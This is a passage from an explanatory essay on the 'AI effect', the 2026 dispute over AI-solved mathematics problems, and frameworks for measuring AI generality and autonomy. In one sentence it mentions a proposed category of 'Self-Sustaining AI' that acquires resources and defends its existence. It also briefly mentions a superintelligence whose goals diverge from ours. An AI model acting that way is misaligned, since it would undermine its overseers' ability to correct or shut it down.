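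They drew up a list of 20 human attributes. People share ten of these with AI, including using logic and language, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

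In the main test, about 800 people read an article, half of them on the AI revolution and half on what makes trees remarkable. They then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees. Further experiments tested whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and whether thinking of any non-human thing in human terms would have the same effect. The effect held up, and just mentioning AI's progress was enough to produce it. The whole series had 5,111 participants.

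Santoro and Monin used the name "AI effect" for this tendency to put more weight on what machines lack, but that is only half of what the phrase usually means. They had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that humans share with machines, and people did not. Readers of the AI article considered logic just as essential to being human as the others did. If Tesler was right, logic should have lost some of its standing once machines became good at it. However, Santoro and Monin asked what makes someone human, which isn't quite the same as asking what makes something intelligent.

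In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin also point out that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models famous. They wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened by them. The first survey would be worth repeating too, since chatbots now make jokes and seem to have personalities.

The best-known evidence on how people apply the label "AI" is a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). They asked some participants which products on a list used AI, and asked others the same question about automation, machine learning or robotics. More than half of those asked about AI picked virtual assistants and driverless cars. Only about a third picked Google Search, and fewer picked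 Google Translate, which had used neural networks since 2016.

So people recognised AI in driverless cars, which most of them had never ridden in, but not in a website they might have used that morning. Zhang and Dafoe suggested the AI effect as one possible reason, and inattentive respondents who ticked few boxes as another. The AI effect requires people to have once thought of translation software as AI and then stopped, but a single survey can't show a change over time, and many of those respondents may never have thought about it at all. They may have recognised AI in talking assistants and driverless cars because these look more like the AI in films than a search box does.

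In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) described automated decision systems to people and varied only the noun, using terms such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the term affected how people perceived the systems' properties, such as complexity, and how they evaluated the systems, including how much they trusted them. A company can therefore change what customers think of its software just by renaming it.

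### Moving the goalposts, or learning something?

None of this settles whether people were wrong to change their standards. To accuse people of moving the goalposts is to say that they agreed on a test of intelligence and, as soon as a machine passed it, found a reason why the test never counted. Monin makes this kind of complaint about the refrain "it's just mimicry and pattern matching", since humans also learn by imitation.

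Bailey replies that people had been wrong about the test. They thought a machine could play great chess only by playing as humans do, drawing on many abilities. Then Deep Blue played great chess and could do nothing else. On this view, the AI effect is the discovery that weak AI can do some tasks we thought would require strong AI (here meaning AI at the human level or above).

For chess, this seems decisive. Anyone who keeps the original belief has to credit Deep Blue with general intelligence, which nobody does.

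But the chess result alone didn't show that Deep Blue lacked general intelligence. People learned that by looking at what else the machine could do. Without such a separate observation, the reply can't be proved wrong. If a machine's success at a task is enough to show that the task needed no general intelligence, then no success at any task could count as evidence of general intelligence.

This is why the reply is harder to use against language models. The same model that plays chess also translates, writes software and proves theorems, so no one can say that it can do nothing else. Anyone who still wants to call it narrow has to cite other checkable evidence, such as failures on unfamiliar problems.

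Bailey also concluded that solving tasks with weak AI is no evidence of progress towards strong AI, and that researchers shouldn't work on problems they can't formulate as weak-AI problems. The post makes a wry exception for Google, which could afford a multi-year project that "may or may not solve Natural Language Understanding". The argument looks worse now that work on language has produced the most general systems anyone has built.

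One way to tell whether people adopted a new criterion because they learned something or because they were making excuses is to check whether anyone stated it before a machine met the old one. If someone did, the new criterion can't be a reaction to the machine's success.

| Judgment | New criterion | Did anyone state it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle dismisses Deep Blue, 1996 | Running a program is not enough for a mind. | Yes. Searle argued this in 1980. |
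| Hofstadter changes his mind about chess, 1996 | Great chess doesn't require thought. | Not by him. In 1979 he expected the opposite. |
| IBM denies that Deep Blue uses AI, 1997 | AI means imitating human thinking. | Not as the field's standard. AI researchers had used heuristic search since the 1950s. |
| Goertzel calls language models narrow, 2023 | A general system must cope with tasks far from its training data. | Largely yes. The book on AGI that he co-edited in the 2000s already asked for the ability to learn to solve new problems. |
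| IBM calls ChatGPT narrow, 2023 | Conversation is a single task. | The older view was the reverse. Alan Turing proposed a test by question and answer in 1950 partly because it could cover almost any subject. |

The test is better at detecting excuses than errors. Hofstadter fails it, but he was right to change his mind, because Deep Blue's other limitations supported him. Searle passes it, but philosophers still dispute his argument. The test is also weak because so many people have written about intelligence that somebody has probably proposed every criterion already. It therefore helps to ask whether the people now relying on a criterion used it to judge each other when no machine was involved. Mathematicians have recently had to face that question.

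### The Fields medallists and the meaning of a solved problem

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* noted that the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide.

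Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, which one of them posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. Solving problems, they write, is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of "conceptual understanding and insight".

The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas for years, until ideally a student could learn them from a textbook. They fear that if companies produce true-or-false answers ever faster, the answers will come without the new ideas or the years of discussion and simplification. They also complain of rushed announcements and missing credit for earlier work.

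At first sight, this looks like a clear example of the AI effect. Within days of machines starting to solve the hardest problems, the world's best problem-solvers said that solving problems was never the point. The Hindustan Times article asks whether they are "talking their own book out of fear" and compares them with Socrates, who worried that writing would weaken people's memories.

Two mathematicians made more careful objections in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind and so has an interest on the other side, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of the finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any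 one person to absorb. He thinks that if famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, that is a discovery and not a loss. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, also accepts that understanding matters more than results, but objects that mathematics has never been run that way. Departments count papers and journals compete for results, so he writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it".

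The other reading is that the medallists have noticed something similar to what people noticed about chess. When only humans proved theorems, a solution was good evidence that somebody understood the problem better than before, because there was hardly any other way to get one. Now a company can get the solution before anyone gains that understanding, which may never come. The medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin compared this to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it. A solution is now a less reliable sign of understanding, and it would be odd for mathematicians to go on trusting that sign.

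Tesler's dictum doesn't really describe the medallists. They say outright that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields, and they never suggest that this isn't intelligence or isn't AI. Their argument is about what mathematics is for.

Thurston stated this criterion long beforehand, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He rejected the idea that mathematicians are trying to meet a quota of theorems, and wrote that the measure of success is whether their work "enables *people* to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". He had a computer proof in mind. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a massive automatic computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because mathematicians who already believed the theorem still wanted a proof that a person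 could understand, and that it had little to do with doubts about the proof.

The more recent *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, appeared on 2 June, three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement. It lists understanding among the products of mathematics, alongside results, and objects to companies using particular mathematical tasks to measure how well their products reason in general. Peter Scholze, later one of the 25, called it "a wonderful declaration" (Universiteit Leiden, 2026).

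Thurston's essay is slightly awkward evidence, though, because he too had a personal reason for saying that complete proofs weren't everything. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for announcing a grand result without fully publishing the proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this context. *As Thurston Says* (Hanna and Larvor, 2020) adds that equally distinguished mathematicians give very different accounts of what proof is for. Terence Tao, one of the medallists, had himself taken a broader view in a 2007 essay, *What Is Good Mathematics?*, where he listed about twenty ways for mathematics to be good, one of which was solving an important problem.

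Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, makes this his main objection in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026). He agrees with much of the declaration, and supports part of it with a story. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, hoping to show first that the difference between two successive cubes is never a cube. He wrote out the differences, then the differences of those. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 give 7, 19, 37 and 61, which give 12, 18 and 24, which give 6 and 6. He found that *n*th powers always lead to a constant row of *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). He got nowhere with Fermat, but when teachers later introduced difference sequences, he understood them much better because he had already played with them.

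He still wouldn't sign, because he doesn't believe that mathematics has one primary goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want understanding and treat problems as the means. He thinks mathematicians fall all along this spectrum and that the variety has been good for the subject. He doesn't want to tell the problem-solvers, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He had already set out this view a quarter of a century ago in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*.

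So the medallists' criterion is too old for them to have invented it after a defeat. The older writings don't show that mathematicians agreed on understanding as *the* goal, and Doğan is right that their institutions often behaved as if it weren't. Some signatories have changed their opinions recently, but mostly about the companies. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier and now describes firms racing to build powerful autonomous AI regardless of its value to society.

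The declaration also lets people hold the medallists to a standard of conceptual understanding. If AI systems learned to explain their proofs so well that students understood them better than they understand papers written by humans, that would be a triumph for mathematics by this standard. The medallists could still object that mathematicians had lost the human contact through which ideas pass from one to another, and the declaration does mention a "human transmission chain". But if they said that explanation, too, had only ever been a proxy, the accusation of moving the goalposts would be much harder to answer.

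## How does generality differ from skill, and can it be measured?

Suppose a test has 100 questions, ten from each of ten subjects. One system correctly answers every question in five subjects and none in the other five. Another correctly answers half the questions in every subject. Both score 50%, although one is a specialist and the other a mediocre generalist. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) calls it simplistic to describe a system by its average performance, because very different systems can reach the same average.

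An average score also depends on which questions the examiner chose. Stockfish would score about 90% on a test where 90 of the 100 questions were chess problems, and zero on a test with no chess problems. Anyone measuring generality therefore has to decide which tasks count and how much, and whether to give a system credit for what it can already do or for what it could learn.

### Adding up every possible environment

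Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing tasks by including all of them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions. In their model, the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment, responds with an action, and the cycle repeats.

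One of their examples is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

They then add up the agent's performance over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

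- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
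- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits, about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test.

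Deep Blue does very badly on this measure. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has earned and usually repeats the best one. The crude learner scores higher because many simple environments contain some pattern it can exploit. They also point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

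Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To find K for an environment, you would need to know that no shorter program describes it. You can't check this by running all the shorter programs, because some of them run for ever, and there is no general way to tell in advance which ones will stop with the right answer. Legg and Hutter said they had written a definition rather than a test. They suggested approximating it by generating random programs as environments and weighting the agent's results by the length of each program. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and said it was "not straightforward".

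The weights are also open to dispute. The length of the shortest program depends partly on the programming language, and Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected this to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they had no elegant solution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection seems serious for anyone who cares about practical work, since short programs can't describe tax law or nursing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give universal intelligence as an example of a definition that is presented as neutral while the values built into it go unexamined.

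Even if somebody could calculate Υ, it would combine skill and breadth in one number. If only three environments existed, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earned the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score 1/2. An agent that earned 4/7 of the reward in all three would also score 1/2, because 4/7 × 7/8 = 1/2. The formula penalises extreme specialists such as Deep Blue, but the total does not show whether an agent does a few things very well or many things passably.

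### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of skill measure the wrong thing, because developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. Deep Blue's designers used grandmasters' advice, and AlphaZero's used enormous numbers of practice games.

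This helps explain why chess misled so many people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using an ability that could have gone into learning something else. A program can play well without that ability. Chollet argues that skill at a particular task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. Someone who dismisses chess programs for this reason could therefore still be persuaded by a program that learns a broad range of new skills.

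Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from the practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

His formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. During training, the system receives situations from a task, responds, gets feedback and revises its skill program. After training, the final skill program responds to new situations on its own. In AlphaZero's case, the learning algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished chess player is the skill program.

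He also distinguishes degrees of generalization. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility doesn't generalize, because it never meets a situation it hasn't already covered. An image classifier that can tell cats from dogs in new pictures generalizes locally. A robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would generalize broadly. People go further and handle entirely new kinds of task. A stricter version of this test requires a situation to be new to the developers as well as to the system, since otherwise the developers may have solved the problem in advance.

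Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chollet doesn't think an absolute scale makes sense. He would compare machines with people on tasks within human experience. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles that assume only the knowledge people seem to be born with, such as basic ideas of number and geometry, and the knowledge that objects persist and some things pursue goals. The puzzles use no language or learned symbols. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy, according to Aguilera Briones.

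The original puzzles measured success more directly than efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a newer version that counts how many moves a system needs to solve an interactive environment it has never seen. A system beats the benchmark if it needs no more moves than people do, averaged over all the private environments. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

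*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but can't yet do much, while the adult can do far more. Chollet's definition favours the child if the child learns more from the same experience, but the adult would still be more useful for a task that must be done soon, such as completing a tax return.

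Likewise, a language model that has learned a thousand different tasks by reading much of the internet is general-purpose, however inefficiently it learned them. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting how well the model will handle a task unlike any of those.

### Plotting success against difficulty

Burden and Hernández-Orallo go back to measuring what a system can do now, but they replace the average with a curve. They borrowed the idea from item response theory, a statistical method for scoring exams that accounts for the difficulty of each question. The curve plots how often the system succeeds at tasks of each level of difficulty. The area under the curve measures the system's capability, and how steeply the curve falls measures its generality.

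A sudden collapse in an agent's success rate as tasks get harder is a sign of generality. For example, if tasks have ten levels of difficulty, agent A, which solves every task up to level 5 and none above it, is more general than agent B, which solves half the tasks at every level.

| | Success at levels 1–5 | Success at levels 6–10 | Area under the curve | Steepest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 0% | (5 × 1) + (5 × 0) = 5 | From 100% to 0%, between levels 5 and 6 |
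| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | None |

The two agents are equally capable by this measure, but A is more general. It can do every task up to a certain difficulty, so if you know that a task is at level 4, you know that A can do it. B solves some very hard tasks but fails half of the easiest ones.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate this with agents that have to reach a goal on a grid. They define a grid's difficulty as the probability that a randomly moving agent would fail to reach the goal. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. Another agent might succeed only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid, perhaps because the goal was nearly always there during training. If both halves contain the same mix of difficulties, this second agent would produce B's flat curve.

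The area also has an advantage over an average, because adding levels that an agent fails completely does not change it. Suppose an examiner adds ninety harder levels at which A and B fail every task. If each level has the same number of tasks, both averages fall from 50% to 5% even though neither agent has become worse, while both areas remain at 5.

Steepness is harder to interpret than area. An agent that solved everything at all ten levels would also have a flat curve, but it would be more general than B. Burden and Hernández-Orallo therefore use steepness mainly to compare systems with similar areas. The curve also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. B might always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, or it might have a 50% chance of solving each one.

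Measured generality also depends on the difficulty scale. Language models solve some problems that almost no one can solve and fail at some that children find easy. On a scale based on what is hard for people, a model's curve could therefore slope gently and make the model look patchy, while the same answers could produce a steep curve on a scale based on what is hard for machines.

The measure's main limitation, which Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge, is that it doesn't capture whether a system can do tasks from very different domains. If you tested Stockfish only on chess problems, it could get a steep curve with a large area, and so count as both capable and general. The curve measures how evenly a system covers the tasks chosen for the test, not whether those tasks were varied enough.

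### Two columns or five levels?

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known scheme for describing breadth directly, a grid with performance levels as rows and generality as columns. The lowest row is for systems with no AI. Above that, "Emerging" means roughly the level of an unskilled person, "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" means the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" the 99th. "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone.

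The columns are "narrow", for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and "general", for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, is a Virtuoso in the narrow column. The chatbots of 2023 were only Emerging, but they were in the general column, so they counted as "Emerging AGI". Separate columns improve on a single score because AlphaGo's skill doesn't count as generality.

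Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". They propose five levels, plus a null level for systems that can't do anything in any domain. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had already put a "broad" column between narrow and general.

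| Level | What the system can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single speciality | Master one task, without being able to transfer to even closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| 2. Task domain mastery | Master a group of related tasks with a common structure, such as board games | Waymo's driverless car |
| 3. Multiple task domains | Work in several domains that call for different cognitive abilities, such as language, logic and creativity | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
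| 4. Majority of task domains | Work in most domains of human cognitive work | None |
| 5. Fully general | Do every human cognitive task | None |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same level of generality, level 3, although the newer model was considerably better and could also operate a computer. They record those differences on other scales, including one for autonomy, which is right if generality is a separate property. But level 3 is very wide. A system could reach it by doing three kinds of work and still be there after learning thirty. The scheme also doesn't list the domains of human cognitive work, which you would need to check whether today's best models have reached level 4, though it would be easy to argue that they have.

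The grid has only two columns, but Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, and that range can be any size. It also changes with the level chosen. A chatbot might do 80 out of 100 kinds of task as well as an unskilled person, 40 as well as the median professional, and two better than anyone. It would be general by the lowest standard and narrow by the highest. A claim that a system is "general" is therefore incomplete without a standard for how well it must do each task. Lawmakers need something easier to check, and some have used the amount of computing power that went into training as a rough stand-in for generality.

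### Two lists of ten abilities

Two recent frameworks take their lists of mental abilities from more than a century of research on human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It derives ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human abilities by how people's results on different tests correlate. Each ability counts for 10% of a total "AGI score".

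Some of the tests are questions, such as what happens when you drop a glass bottle on concrete or how the Cold War ended. Others involve remembering the plot of a film, keeping to a musical beat, or drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
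| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Although models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, GPT-5's scores range from zero to full marks. It scored zero on storing long-term memories, so even perfect scores everywhere else would have given it a total of only 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with that total would still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full set of scores along with the total, since an average can hide a serious weakness.

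Hendrycks and colleagues also think developers cover up some of the gaps. A model that can't form lasting memories can reread a huge amount of text each time, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. The criticism is fair for memory over weeks or months, but less convincing for looking things up, since well-educated adults do that constantly without being thought less versatile.

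The published scores stop at GPT-5, which is now several generations old. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its figures for a frontier model from the same table. Today's models would presumably do better, but we can't tell how much better from GPT-5's 57%. People also have to apply the framework by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may give different scores.

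Google DeepMind's framework, which Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026, has ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking), executive functions (including planning and resisting impulses), problem solving and social cognition. It illustrates the method with three hypothetical systems and has no scores for real models.

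The lists overlap but weight the same abilities differently. Mathematics and general knowledge together make up a fifth of the score in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, whereas Burnell and colleagues treat knowledge as part of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score. Burnell and colleagues would report it separately, because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. They also list social cognition as a separate ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over several other abilities.

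The frameworks differ more in how they compare systems with people. Burnell and colleagues would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms. They would keep the tasks private so that developers couldn't train on them, and outsiders would audit the results. They would not combine the results into an overall total.

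One of their hypothetical systems is above the human median in all ten faculties. Half of all people are above the median in any one faculty, but far fewer are above it in all ten, so such a system would have more even abilities than most of the people in the sample.

Burnell and colleagues also take a different view of tools, and would test the whole system, including any tools built into it, because that is what people will use. They admit that this can spoil a test, because a question about history no longer measures the system's memory if it can search the internet. They also find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, so researchers will need better tests of these abilities before anyone can produce a full profile.

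### Does AGI have to be autonomous?

None of these measures depends on whether a person approves the system's actions. Chollet comes closest when he describes broad generalization as handling a wide category of tasks "without further human intervention", but he means that developers don't have to adapt the system to each new situation. A system could meet that condition and still wait for permission before every action.

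Some definitions of AGI require autonomy. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People often leave out the words "highly autonomous systems", as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do when they criticise the definition for reducing the goals of research to economic value. Aguilera Briones even says the definition doesn't state its position on autonomy. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further than the charter by setting numerical minimums for both autonomy and generality, so a system that can do a wide range of tasks can fail to qualify because it depends too much on people.

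| Definition | Does it require autonomy? |
|---|---|
| Gubrud's 1997 article | No. |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book on AGI | Yes, to a reasonable degree. |
| OpenAI's charter | Yes. The systems must be "highly autonomous". |
| Morris and colleagues' grid | No. It rates performance and generality. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No. They test cognitive abilities, including planning. |
| Burnell and colleagues | No, though a system must be able to plan and pursue goals. |
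| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Yes. It sets minimum values. |

Hendrycks and colleagues give separate names to two kinds of system that need autonomy. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Recursive AI" can do all the research needed to create much more advanced AI without human input. They note that strategically important kinds of AI such as these could arrive before or after AGI.

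They also mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. This test wouldn't measure generality or autonomy. As they point out, the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

Aguilera Briones thinks a definition of AGI can require autonomy or not, but should say which. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a system that only answers people's prompts could qualify. A chatbot without tools that got full marks for all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities, but did nothing until somebody typed a question, would be AGI by their definition but not by OpenAI's. It might meet OpenAI's definition if someone connected it to a company's computers and let it work unsupervised, even if nobody taught it anything new.

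## What is autonomy, and what sets how much of it a system has?

OpenAI's definition of AGI requires it to be "highly autonomous", but people use the word "autonomous" in at least three ways. It can mean that a system runs for a long time without anyone intervening, that it chooses how to reach a goal someone gave it, or that it sets its own goals. A thermostat is autonomous only in the first sense. A coding agent asked to fix a bug is also autonomous in the second sense, because it decides which files to read and what to change, but the programmer chose the goal. Toddlers are autonomous in the third sense because they set their own goals, even though they can achieve very few of them without an adult.

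Companies that sell agents emphasise different senses of autonomy. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is mainly about working without help. Anthropic's definition, in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", is about choosing the means. Neither definition requires an agent to set its own goals, but an agent told to "make the company more profitable" has so much left to decide that choosing the means starts to look like choosing the goals.

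In *Autonomy*, a chapter for a handbook on the ethics of AI, Wheeler divides machine autonomy into two kinds. A fully autonomous machine would form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. People imagine this kind when they think of a superintelligent machine whose goals diverge from ours. A machine has the milder kind when people hand it a significant degree of control within some domain, as they do with self-driving cars. This milder kind includes both running unattended and choosing the means, so the main difference between Wheeler's two kinds is whether a machine sets its own goals.

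Wheeler builds on the work of the philosopher Margaret Boden, who treated autonomy as a matter of degree. She asked how far a system's own experience has shaped its behaviour, how far the behaviour emerges from within rather than from a designer's master plan, and how far the system can reflect on its own mechanisms and change them. In a well-known example of emergence, each bird in a simulation followed only three rules, roughly to keep some distance from its neighbours, not to stray too far from them, and to match their speed. Together the birds formed flocks that stayed intact while steering around obstacles. Wheeler adds that such self-organization can't be enough for autonomy, because slime moulds and some chemical reactions also self-organize.

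AlphaZero counts as more autonomous than Deep Blue on Boden's first question, even though the two were equally independent during a match. Her questions are about where a system's behaviour comes from, so you can't use them to work out whether anyone is supervising it.

Wheeler ends by speculatively linking his two kinds of autonomy. He suggests that a self-driving car might be safer if it could reflect on how its actions affect people, and that an agent with its own life-plan would be even better at this, provided it had empathy for humankind. The life-plan seems unnecessary, since a car could weigh the consequences for a cyclist without one.

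### More automation is not always more autonomy

David Kaber, who studies how people work with machines, argues that autonomy requires viability, independence and self-governance, and that automating a system further isn't enough to make it autonomous (summarised in Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026, *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*). In practice, he distinguishes automation from autonomy by the demands a system makes on its environment, on the people who work with it, and on the procedures for its task. Roughly, a viable system copes with its surroundings as they are, an independent one doesn't need people's help, and a self-governing one doesn't need someone else's step-by-step rules.

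A welding robot in a car factory is automated but doesn't have much autonomy. It does the whole weld without human help, but engineers have bolted it to the floor, put a fence around it, arranged for every car body to arrive in exactly the same position, and programmed each movement. Buying a hundred more of these robots would make the factory more automated without making any robot more autonomous. A rescue robot that finds its own way through a collapsed building has more autonomy in Kaber's sense, even if it takes over only a small part of the rescuers' work.

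Kaber's standard is stricter than ordinary usage. A thermostat would fail on self-governance because it follows a rule someone else gave it. Most scales in practical use measure only how much is left for a person to do.

### What the scales measure

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. It has ten levels, which later writers usually give in roughly this form:

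| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The person decides and acts. |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options. |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few. |
| 4 | Suggests one option. |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves. |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts. |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person. |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked. |
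| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to. |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person. |

The scale describes how a person and a computer share a single decision and what the person finds out afterwards. The computer acts equally freely at levels 7, 8 and 9, which differ only in how it reports to the person.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that one number was not enough, because each stage of a task can have its own level. The stages they separated were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, software that reads X-rays might do nearly all of the analysis, while a doctor still chooses the treatment and carries it out. An average of the four levels would not show which stages the software does and which the doctor does.

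Car makers use six levels of driving automation from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). At level 0 the driver does everything. A level 1 car has one assistance feature, and a level 2 car combines several while the driver stays engaged. A level 3 car does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 the car needs no driver under those conditions, and at level 5 it never needs one.

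Moving from level 3 to level 4 clearly increases autonomy, because a person no longer has to stand by. Moving from level 4 to level 5 mostly widens the range of places and weather in which the car can drive, since a level 4 taxi inside its own city needs no more help from its passengers than a level 5 taxi would.

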